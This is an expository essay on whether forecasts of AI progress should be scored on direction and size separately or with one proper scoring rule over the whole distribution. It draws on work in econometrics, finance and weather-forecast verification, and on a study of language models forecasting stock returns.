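# Scoring direction and size separately in forecasts of AI progress

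## What direction and size mean in a forecast of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, or the consequences, such as company revenue or new dangers. AI researchers, skilled amateur forecasters and members of the public make them in surveys, in tournaments and on prediction websites. Most are numbers, so anyone can later compare them with what happened.

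A forecast that a test score will rise from 40 to 60 percent contains a claim about direction (up) and a claim about size (20 points). If the score then climbs to 90, the forecaster was right about the direction and badly wrong about the size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems. Later problem sets may prove harder, but judging by this result, the experts were right to expect a rise, and it came years earlier than they forecast. It is still an open question whether such forecasts should get one overall score or separate scores for direction and size.

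Readers of AI forecasts often separate direction from size informally. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed predictions of when AI will match people across most economically valuable work. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, but how far they moved depended heavily on how the milestone was defined. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues treat the direction of the shift as robust and the exact dates as fragile. Their judgment is about the forecasts and has not yet been tested against outcomes, so even the direction on which forecasters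 agree could still be wrong.

### What forecasters predict

Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized suite of datasets and tasks with measures of success fixed beforehand. The score is usually the share of items a system gets right. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 page from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A benchmark forecast normally concerns only the first, so a forecaster can predict a score perfectly and still learn little about what the system can do elsewhere.

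Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, meaning the best score any AI system has achieved on the benchmark so far, rather than a particular model's score, so they don't have to guess which company will be ahead. The state-of-the-art score also cannot fall unless someone changes the test or withdraws a result.

Forecasts of AI progress take a few forms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes two of them, both based on the time horizon used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes half the time. A stricter version requires success 80 percent of the time. The first form predicts a score by a date. The institute asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any system would reach by the end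 of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. The second form predicts the date of a milestone. The institute asked when an AI system would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2028.

The remaining form is a yes-or-no question, which the forecaster answers with a probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models, for instance from "low" to "medium" in cybersecurity. A question like this specifies a direction but doesn't measure size. If the question is whether a score will pass 75 percent, 76 and 99 both count as "yes".

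A forecast in one form can often be converted into another. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people answer questions about numbers and dates by drawing a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they think each value is. Anyone can then use the curve to find the probability that the outcome will exceed a given threshold, or to answer any other yes-or-no question about that quantity. A single-number forecast contains far less information.

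Medians and credible intervals convey more than a bare number but less than a full curve. A forecaster's median is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A credible interval is a range that she believes contains the outcome with a stated probability. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, put her median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 at $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. Her 60 percent credible interval therefore runs from $60 billion to $300 billion, extending much further above the median than below it.

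Published "median forecasts" usually come from a group. In the survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the aggregate is the median of the forecasters' individual medians. The spread of those medians shows how much the forecasters disagree. It isn't a credible interval, because forecasters can give similar medians while each is very unsure of their own.

### Reference value, direction, size and gain ratio

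A change has a direction and a size only relative to a reference value, *r*. This may be the last observed value, a projection of the recent trend, or another forecast. The forecast is *f* and the outcome is *y*.

- Direction is whether *y* lies above or below *r*. A forecaster calls the direction correctly when *f* and *y* fall on the same side of *r*.
- Size is how far *y* lies from *r*, or |*y* − *r*|, on a stated scale. The scale needs stating because a time horizon that goes from 1.5 to 3 hours has grown by an hour and a half, or by one doubling.

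For dates the signs turn over: a milestone that arrives before the reference date means faster progress.

The gain ratio compares the change a forecaster predicted with the change that occurred, both measured from the last observed value *x*:

gain ratio = (*f* − *x*) / (*y* − *x*)

A ratio of 1 means that the forecast change from the last value equaled the actual change. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that the forecast change was too small, and a ratio above 1 means that it was too large. A negative ratio means that the forecast had the wrong direction. The ratio is undefined when nothing changed and unstable when the actual change was tiny, so it suits quantities that change substantially.

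The idea is old in economics. In *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, the econometrician Henri Theil (1960) compared predicted changes in the Dutch economy with actual changes. He counted forecasts with the wrong sign separately from those with the right sign that predicted too small or too large a change. He also fitted a single ratio to all the pairs and found that predicted changes averaged 0.7 of the actual ones.

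An invented example shows how much depends on the reference value. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40, and extending the recent trend by a year gives 55. Forecaster A predicts 60 and forecaster B predicts 50. A year later, the score is 75.

| Forecast | Value | Direction against last value (40) | Direction against trend (55) | Gain ratio | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60 | right | right | 0.57 | 15 |
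| Forecaster B | 50 | right | wrong | 0.29 | 25 |
| Trend carried forward | 55 | right | no call | 0.43 | 20 |
| No change | 40 | no call | wrong | 0 | 35 |

A and B both have the direction right relative to the last value, so they get the same direction score. Relative to the trend, only A has it right, because B expected progress to slow down and it sped up. But A was still far off on size, predicting a gain of only 20 points when the actual gain was 35.

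Real forecasts can look just as different depending on the starting point. Cotra also predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. The top score was 154, the index had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year, and her median for the end of 2026 was 169. Her forecast is 15 points above the last value but half a point below the 169.5 that a year's growth at the recent rate would give. That half-point gap is too small to justify calling her forecast a prediction of slower progress.

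Even the last value can change. Theil measured each predicted change from the previous year's figure as forecasters knew it at the time, and each actual change from the figure as statisticians later corrected it, because he did not want to blame forecasters for bad data about the past. In AI, the last value can change while forecasts are still being collected. While respondents to the AI Digest survey were still sending in predictions for 2025, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and by Epoch AI's account the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 55.0 to 71.7 percent. A forecast of 65 percent would have meant a ten-point gain before the announcement, but afterwards it would have been below a score already reached.

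### Accuracy and skill

*WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, defines accuracy as the level of agreement between the forecast and what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally one that takes no expertise to produce. Separating the two avoids crediting forecasters with skill when they were accurate only because the weather was easy to predict.

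The usual formula, given in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary*, is

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Here the score is the error in points, so a perfect score is 0. Measured against the trend, A's skill is (15 − 20) / (0 − 20), or 0.25, and B's is −0.25. Measured against the assumption that nothing would change, A's skill is 0.57 and B's is 0.29, so both forecasts look good.

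Those last two figures match the gain ratios only because A and B both guessed too low. Someone who said 90 would have missed by 15 points, as A did, and would have had the same skill of 0.57, but a gain ratio of 1.43. The gain ratio shows whether a forecaster expected too much or too little, which an error in points does not.

One question cannot establish skill, because A might have been lucky. A forecaster has directional skill if they call directions right more often than someone whose calls are unrelated to the outcomes, and size skill if they predict the size of changes more accurately than a simple baseline does. Showing either kind of skill requires many forecasts and formal tests that separate skill from luck.

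The two baselines that matter most for AI are the no-change baseline, which forecasts that a quantity will stay where it is, and the trend baseline, which extends its recent movement. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, used both to judge American economic forecasters. He regarded the simplest versions as minimal standards that could screen out poor forecasts but could not show that the rest were good. He also noted that the no-change baseline is repeatedly too low for a series that keeps growing, and that the trend baseline largely removes this bias but does badly when the series turns or slows sharply. Because AI scores mostly rise, the no-change baseline is easy to beat.

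A trend can be projected in more than one way. Zarnowitz tried extending the latest change and also tried extending the average of past changes. Suppose that in the invented example the score had been 24 two years ago and 25 a year ago, before reaching 40. The latest change is 15 points, which gives the projection of 55. The average change is 8 points, which gives 48. Against that projection, forecaster B has the direction right after all. Anyone scoring direction against a trend should therefore choose the projection method before the outcome is known.

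### Three positions on scoring

People who want two scores argue that ordinary error measures omit useful information about whether a forecast got the direction right. In *An Expanded Prediction-Realization Diagram for Assessing Forecast Errors*, Pearson (2007) values Theil's method of plotting predicted against actual changes because it shows accuracy about direction. People who want one score would have forecasters give a full probability distribution and would grade it with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Direction and size both affect that score, but neither is scored separately. Others would score a forecast by how much it helps someone make a good decision, which the WMO guide calls value and distinguishes from accuracy. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but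 nearly useless.

The disagreement is partly about statistics. If AI forecasters have answered too few questions for anyone to tell directional skill from luck, a separate score for direction will mostly record noise. The disagreement is also about how much credit a correct forecast of "up" deserves when benchmark scores seldom go down, and whether 20 points on one benchmark is comparable with 20 points on another, or even with 20 points higher up the same one. The forecasting records of 2021 to 2026 provide evidence on whether forecasters can have one skill without the other. If they can, someone still has to identify which decisions depend on knowing the direction of AI progress and which on knowing its size.

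## The case for scoring direction and size separately

A forecaster may be able to predict the direction of a change but not its size, or the reverse. Before a company publishes its earnings, for example, an analyst may expect the share price to move by about 8 percent without knowing whether it will rise or fall. If AI forecasters are also better at predicting one than the other, a single score will blend the two skills. Most of the evidence on this comes from finance and economics, where forecasters have far more outcomes to learn from than AI forecasters do.

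### Two kinds of knowledge

Any change is a sign multiplied by a size:

change = sign of the change × absolute change

The sign is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, so a fall of 5 percent is −1 × 5 percent. The split loses no information, because multiplying the sign by the size gives the original change.

Anatolyev and Gospodinov (2010), in *Modeling financial return dynamics via decomposition*, built a model of US stock returns on this identity. Stock returns are barely predictable, but their direction and their volatility (how much prices swing) depend considerably more on the past. So the model has one equation for the probability of a rise and another for the absolute return. A copula, a function for joining two distributions, allows for the possibility that large moves are more likely than small ones to be falls. The model forecast returns better than the usual regression, which predicts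 the return in one step. Anatolyev, Gospodinov and colleagues (2017), in *Foreign exchange predictability and the carry trade*, later got similar results for currencies.

*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (Brou and Luger, 2026) gives a toy example of how the one-step approach can fail. One signal determines only whether the return is positive, and a second, unrelated signal determines only how large it is. Using the first signal to predict the sign and the second to predict the size gives every return exactly. A linear regression on both signals leaves about 60 percent of the variation in returns unexplained. It gives the second signal a weight of zero because high values of that signal occur equally often with large gains and large losses.

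Real data are much less tidy. Brou and Luger used monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, minus the return on a safe asset, from 1948 to 2021. The short-term interest rate correlated most strongly with the sign of the result, at −0.14. The default yield spread, a measure of the extra interest that riskier companies pay to borrow, correlated most strongly with its size, at 0.17. Both correlations are weak, but no predictor's correlation with the return itself was stronger than 0.10.

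Their own model first predicts the size of the return and then the probability of a rise given that size. They tested it on 487 months by moving an imaginary dollar into stocks when the forecast was positive and into the safe asset when it was negative. With three predictors, the dollar grew to $182 between 1981 and 2021, compared with $113 using the linear regression and $105 from holding stocks throughout. The strategy earned less with four to six predictors, so some of the advantage depends on the number of predictors chosen.

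A split model's success doesn't prove that the score should be split, since both models produce a single forecast. The way Brou and Luger chose predictors is more relevant to scoring. They ranked the candidate sets by how well the resulting forecasts separated rises from falls. When they ranked them by squared error instead, the chosen predictors did worse on later data, especially in the linear regression.

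A forecaster can also know the likely size of a miss without knowing its direction. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, studied how far economic growth ends up from published forecasts, so their reference value is itself a forecast. One of their models assumes that misses in either direction are equally likely and predicts only their size. Their German results suggest that a growth forecast made in mid-September should have an 80 percent interval of about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 points for the next. These intervals help a reader judge how much to trust the published forecast, even with no idea whether it is too high or too low.

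### What users gain from a forecast

Economists used to wonder why profit-seeking firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by the usual error measures. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, answered that those measures may have little to do with profit. They calculated what a trader would have earned by acting on forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills, and found that the earnings were only very weakly related to the forecasts' errors. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, the correlation between profit and root mean squared error was not significant and often had the wrong sign, with larger errors going with higher profit. Directional accuracy, however, was significantly correlated with profit.

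Part of this result follows from how the imaginary trader behaves. At least one of the trading rules was essentially to buy when a rise was forecast and sell when a fall was forecast. Under such a rule, only the forecast's direction can affect profit. The finding is still useful because many real decisions also depend only on direction, but it doesn't show that direction matters more than size in general.

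There is also a mathematical reason why useful directional skill can be nearly invisible in squared error. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R^2 and Directional Accuracy*, considers a forecaster who calls the direction of a stock index correctly with probability *p*, where being right has nothing to do with how far the index moves. If *p* is 0.55, the forecaster should not predict a full-sized move. The gains from the 55 percent of correct calls mostly cancel against the losses from the other 45 percent, so the forecast with the smallest squared error is only a tenth of the typical move, in the direction called. Compared with the no-change baseline, it removes this share of the squared error:

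share removed = κ(2*p* − 1)²

The constant κ depends on how much the sizes vary, and Zhang estimates it at about 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500. A forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time therefore removes about half a percent of the squared error, and one who is right 60 percent removes 2.2 percent. In Zhang's simulations, bad luck sometimes made even the best possible forecasts look worse than no forecast. Someone who looked only at squared error could easily dismiss a forecaster whose calls were worth money.

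The same formula can also be used to argue against using two scores. Under its assumptions, squared error does respond to directional skill, and the two measures differ mainly in how easy that skill is to see.

A direction score can also reveal a lack of skill. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports 918 experiments with neural networks trained to minimize squared error on hourly financial data. Averaged over 54 combinations of model, asset category and forecast horizon, the networks predicted the direction correctly 50.08 percent of the time, and no combination did meaningfully better than chance. Someone who compared only the networks' errors could have chosen the best one without discovering this.

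Currency trading provides further evidence that profit is linked to predicting direction correctly. Moosa and Vaz, in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, applied three forecasting models to 45 currency pairs and found that profit correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. They also point out that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For instance, a correctly predicted rise may be too small to cover the cost of trading.

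A hit rate also counts every call equally, but a trader earns more from some calls than from others, so which calls a forecaster gets right can matter more than how many. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated daily trading over 1988 by forecasters with fixed hit rates. A forecaster who was right on 55 percent of days would have lost about $1,700 on average trading one corn contract, but made about $6,400 trading one soybean contract. Trading costs were similar, but soybean prices moved much more that year.

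They then tested what happens when a trader chooses forecasters by different measures. Two statistical models and a group of university experts predicted hog prices every quarter. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, an imaginary trader followed whichever of the three had the best record over the previous year. Judging the record by squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and judging it by past trading profit earned $669. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, which over 64 quarters leaves an uncertainty of at least $250 on each average, so the gap could be due to chance. The better measure was also profit rather than the hit rate, and profit weights each directional call by the size of the move that followed. The experiment therefore supports scoring forecasts by the results of the decisions they inform at least as much as it supports a separate score for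 direction.

### What separate scores show about language models

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent use of separate scores. It tested language models on 396 tasks. In each task, the model predicted the return on one S&P 500 stock over a period ranging from one day to about six months. The model could use tools to look up prices, technical indicators and news, but only information available on the day of the forecast. The forecast dates ran from May 2025 to June 2026.

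A forecast in the wrong direction, or a forecast of exactly zero, scores nothing. A forecast in the right direction scores

100 × 2 × (smaller of the two sizes) / (sum of the two sizes)

where the two sizes are the predicted and the actual absolute return. If a stock rises by 5 percent, a forecast of +3 scores 75, a forecast of +0.5 scores about 18, and a forecast of −1 scores 0. The direction score *D* is the hit rate in percent. The size score *M* is the average score on the tasks where the model got the direction right. The joint score *S* is the average over all tasks, which equals *D* × *M* / 100.

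Guo and colleagues tested three leading general-purpose models, two smaller models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and a simple momentum rule as a baseline. They then trained the two smaller models for the task, first on worked examples and later by trial and error with the joint score as the reward. The last column gives the median ratio of predicted to actual size, ignoring direction.

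| Forecaster | *D* | *M* | *S* | Predicted ÷ actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 60.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 45.5 | 0.39 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 79.4 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 0.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6 | 64.2 | 52.4 | 0.44 |
| 8B before training | 65.1 | 36.8 | 24.0 | 0.14 |
| 8B after training | 72.1 | 65.2 | 47.0 | 0.79 |
| 30B before training | 67.9 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 0.18 |
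| 30B after training | 78.3 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 0.86 |

The momentum rule had the worst direction score in the table and the best size score. Among the language models, GLM-5.3 was best at direction, while the trained 30B model was best at size and had the best joint score. GLM-5.3's lead in direction is about 13 tasks and could be luck. Still, someone reading only the joint scores of 52.4 and 54.7 could not tell that the two models had different strengths.

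The separate scores also show what the training changed. Guo and colleagues split each improvement in the joint score into parts due to direction and size. For the 30B model, direction accounted for 5.7 points and size for 21.6, or 79 percent of the total. For the 8B model, size accounted for 84.5 percent. Before training, both models mostly predicted moves that were far too small.

A small forecast can be the right one. By Zhang's reasoning, a forecaster who expects to be right about the direction 60 percent of the time and wants to minimize squared error should predict a fifth of the typical move. The joint score doesn't reward this caution, so training on it teaches a model to predict larger moves even if it has learned nothing about stocks.

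Guo and colleagues shuffled the trained 8B model's forecasts among tasks with the same time span, pairing each with the wrong stock or date. The shuffled forecasts contained almost no information about which stocks would move most, yet their size score, *M*, was 55.3, compared with 36.8 for the untrained model and 65.2 for the trained one. Most of the improvement in *M* could therefore have come from learning how large moves usually are, which is why a size score needs a baseline as much as a hit rate does. The rest of the improvement looks like knowledge of particular cases, since the rank correlation between predicted and actual sizes rose from 0.06 to 0.31 with training.

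Guo and colleagues used outcomes to choose the questions, keeping a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that later happened. These scores therefore don't measure how well the models would do on an ordinary list of stocks. The researchers also scored all 412 candidate tasks from the last four months of forecast dates, only 130 of which had passed this screen. On the full set, the trained 30B model's joint score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, still the highest. The trained 8B model fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the momentum rule's 28.3, and GLM-5.3 fell from 28.1 to 19.3. Guo and colleagues report only joint scores for the full set, so readers can't tell whether the models lost more on direction or on size.

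The general-purpose models came out after most or all of the forecast dates, so their high direction scores may be partly due to training data that included some of the outcomes. That would help explain why their joint scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the last, while the momentum rule's joint score barely changed.

### The trouble with multiplying

Suppose a stock has a 60 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 40 percent chance of falling by 5 percent. The average outcome is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 percent, so buying it is a bad bet. Yet a forecaster who wants the best joint score should report +1. That scores 100 points 60 percent of the time, an average of 60. Reporting −5 scores an average of 40, and reporting the mean, −1.4, scores 17.5. Even if the possible fall were 50 percent instead of 5, the best report would still be +1, because a forecast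 in the wrong direction scores zero however large the loss.

Some ordinary measures have the same fault. Absolute error also favors +1 here, because +1 is the median outcome, while squared error favors −1.4. But the joint score is meant to account for size, and in this example it leaves out the size that matters most.

Supporters of separate scores can reply that nobody has to multiply them. If *D* and *M* are reported side by side, a reader who only needs to know whether to buy or sell can prefer GLM-5.3 on the selected tasks, and a reader who needs to know how much prices will move can prefer the trained 30B model. Multiplying the scores forces both readers to accept the same trade-off between the two skills.

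That reply is right, but *M* would still leave out the large loss, because it covers only calls that got the direction right. A forecaster who said +1 every time would have a *D* of 60 and a perfect *M* of 100. *M* also covers a different set of tasks for each model, depending on which directions that model got right.

Scoring size on every question, whatever the direction, would fix both of these problems but leave another. In the example, a forecaster with perfect knowledge would give a 60 percent chance of a rise and an average size of 2.6 percent. Anyone who combined those two numbers as if direction and size were unrelated would expect a gain of (0.6 − 0.4) × 2.6, or about 0.5 percent, when the true average is a loss of 1.4 percent. The error arises because the falls are larger than the rises, which the two numbers don't show. Anatolyev and Gospodinov's copula is meant to capture this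 connection between direction and size.

For monthly stock returns, the connection between direction and size seems weak, and Brou and Luger found that different ways of modeling it gave about equally accurate forecasts. The connection may well be stronger for AI benchmarks. Suppose the best score so far is 40 out of 100 and the trend points to 55. The outcome can fall short of the trend by at most 15 points, because the best score can't go down, but it can exceed the trend by as much as 45. Any surprise larger than 15 points will therefore be above the trend.

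A better version of the two-score approach would ask for the size separately in each direction: the probability that the outcome will be above the reference value, how far above it will be if it is above, and how far below if it is below. Those three answers are already a rough probability distribution. In the stock example they are 60 percent, 1 percent and 5 percent, which give an average loss of 1.4 percent.

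## The case for one score over the whole distribution

Instead of asking for a few numbers about direction and size, supporters of a single score would grade the forecaster's whole distribution.

### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60 percent chance that a benchmark score will end up above its trend. The crudest way to grade her is to mark "above" right or wrong. She then has no reason to report 60 percent rather than 51 or 99, because all three count as a call of "above", which she expects to be right 60 percent of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this score as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score, but many dishonest reports do equally well.

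The Brier score removes the tie:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 percent expects a score of 0.240 if she reports 60 percent, 0.248 if she reports 51 and 0.392 if she reports 99. The Brier score is strictly proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes.

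A score can be based on probabilities and still not be proper. For example, a rule could give forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. A forecaster who believes one of two outcomes is 60% likely would then expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from an honest report and 0.60 from claiming to be certain of that outcome, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

Taking the logarithm of that probability fixes the problem:

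log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are again better. The log score is strictly proper and penalizes overconfidence more severely than the Brier score. Someone who gave a 1 percent chance to an event that then happened gets 4.6, compared with 0.69 for someone who said 50 percent. Someone who said the event was impossible gets an infinite score, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

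### Direction as one threshold among many

In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) built a score for a whole distribution over a quantity, such as a benchmark result, out of yes-or-no scores. An experimenter secretly picks a threshold, uses the forecaster's distribution to find the probability that the outcome will be at or below it, and scores that probability. Because the forecaster doesn't know the threshold, her best strategy is to report the whole distribution honestly. But her score still depends heavily on the threshold, so Matheson and Winkler added up the scores over all thresholds. They also published this approach in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976).

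With the Brier score at each threshold, the total is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of *z* or less, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *y* was *z* or less and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier invented example, the best benchmark score was 40, the trend pointed to 55, and the outcome was 75. Suppose a forecaster had thought that 50, 60 and 70 were equally likely.

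| Thresholds | Her probability that the outcome is higher | Brier score at each threshold | Width in points | Contribution to CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 2/3 | 0.111 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 60 to 70 | 1/3 | 0.444 | 10 | 4.44 |
| 70 to 75 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5.00 |

Her CRPS is the sum, 10.56 points. Thresholds below 50 and above 75 add nothing, because she was certain about those and right. Her direction score against the trend is the Brier score at 55, which is 0.111. Against the last value, 40, it is zero. The CRPS already includes both scores, along with those at the higher thresholds, where she did much worse.

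If a forecaster gives a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery count this as an advantage because it puts single numbers and full distributions on the same scale. A single-number forecast of 60 would have scored 15 here. If the outcome had been 60, it would have scored a perfect 0, and the three-value forecast would have scored 2.22. But if the three values really are equally likely, the three-value forecast has the better expected score, 4.44 against 6.67.

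*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves a result that connects absolute error to direction. If the outcome is 75, a forecast of 60 is on the wrong side of every threshold between 60 and 75, and its absolute error is the length of that range. A forecast of 50 is on the wrong side of every threshold between 50 and 75. That range includes the trend value of 55, so this forecast also gets the direction relative to the trend wrong. An error in size is therefore a collection of directional errors, one for each possible reference value between the forecast and the outcome. Squared error counts the same thresholds but gives more weight to those farther from the outcome.

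On this account, a direction score measures accuracy at one threshold, which weakens the claim that direction and size are two different kinds of accuracy. Reporting direction separately is justified only if there is a reason to single out that threshold.

### What a directional call leaves out

Suppose two new forecasters, A and B, divide the possible outcomes for a benchmark into no rise, a small rise, a medium rise and a large rise. The actual rise is large. For ordered categories, the counterpart of the CRPS is the ranked probability score, which here adds up the Brier scores at the three boundaries between categories.

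| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no rise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a small rise | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a medium rise | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a large rise | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Brier score for "any rise" | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Brier score for "medium or large" | 0.4900 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score for "large" | 0.9025 | 0.3025 |
| Ranked probability score | 1.4025 | 0.3750 |
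| Log score | 3.00 | 0.80 |

A and B both gave a 90 percent chance of a rise, so their direction scores are identical. Their ranked probability scores differ because A thought a large rise very unlikely, while B thought it the most likely outcome. If the rise had been small, their direction scores would still have been 0.01 each, but A would have had the better total, 0.1025 against B's 0.775.

Keeping only the direction of each forecaster's median would lose even more information. A's median is a small rise and B's is a medium one, so both would count as "up". So would the forecast of someone who gave a rise a 51 percent chance. Over many questions, two forecasters could have the same hit rate even if one knows which of her calls are doubtful and the other is equally sure of them all.

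Medians and other single-number forecasts also need the right kind of score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process generating the values and always predicted the true average for the day. A "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist won on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error rewards predicting the median, which was well below the average because the values were usually low and occasionally very high. When the statistician switched to predicting the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

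Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. Cotra's revenue forecast, for example, extended much further above her median than below it, so her mean was probably higher. Because squared error rewards reporting the mean, grading her median by it would penalize her for answering the question she was asked.

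### What a single score hides

Defenders of separate scores can use the four-category example to support their own view. Suppose forecaster C expected AI either to stall or to leap ahead, and gave probabilities of 0.34, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.63. C's three Brier scores are 0.1156, 0.1225 and 0.1369, which add up to 0.375, the same total as B's. But C's direction score is more than eleven times as bad as B's, while B did worse on whether the rise would be large. A reader who saw only the totals would see no difference between the two forecasts.

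The log score does separate them, but it gives C the better result, 0.46 against B's 0.80. It depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred, so it doesn't reflect that B put most of the remaining probability on smaller rises while C put most of it on no rise at all. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should matter, whereas atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently, so knowing that a rule is proper isn't enough to decide which one to use.

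A single score can miss a difference in skill, as happened in weather forecasting. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists and by an automated system. Ordinary squared error showed no statistically significant difference between them. A version that gave weight only to extreme temperatures showed that the meteorologists were better at predicting those, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to keep employing them.

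### Weighting the thresholds

The meteorologists' advantage came to light without a new kind of score. The analysts changed only how much each part of the temperature scale counted. The same can be done with the CRPS by adding a weight, *w*(*z*), to each threshold:

weighted CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² *w*(*z*) d*z*

Matheson and Winkler proposed such weights in 1973. If all the weight is on the reference value, the sum becomes the Brier score for direction. Putting the weight on thresholds far above the trend instead gives a score for predicting jumps. The weighted score remains proper as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome, but a forecaster has no incentive to be careful about thresholds with no weight.

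Choosing which cases to score after seeing the outcomes can change which model looks better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when only the occasions on which a record fell were scored. The AI models generally did better when all occasions were scored, with extra weight on extreme values. The physics-based model predicted records more often, so it missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms, which the first method leaves out.

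Judging AI forecasters only on the benchmarks that jumped would favor whoever always predicts jumps. Scoring size only when the forecaster got the direction right, as Guo and colleagues did for stocks, also selects cases partly by outcome.

Weights fixed in advance still favor some forecasters over others. Biegert and colleagues show that their weighted squared error can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it. That probably helped the AI models, which tended to miss records rather than raise false alarms.

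### Plotting every threshold

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues call these plots Murphy diagrams, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every score suited to the quantity requested. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

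They used the plots to compare forecasts of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers, covering 129 quarters between 1982 and 2014. The professionals did better at low inflation thresholds and the consumers at high ones, apparently because the consumers' forecasts had been closer during a run of high inflation up to 1992. At every threshold, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also plotted forecasts of the probability that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter, with the horizontal axis showing the probability at which someone would act on the forecast. But here professional forecasters beat a simple statistical model across the whole plot.

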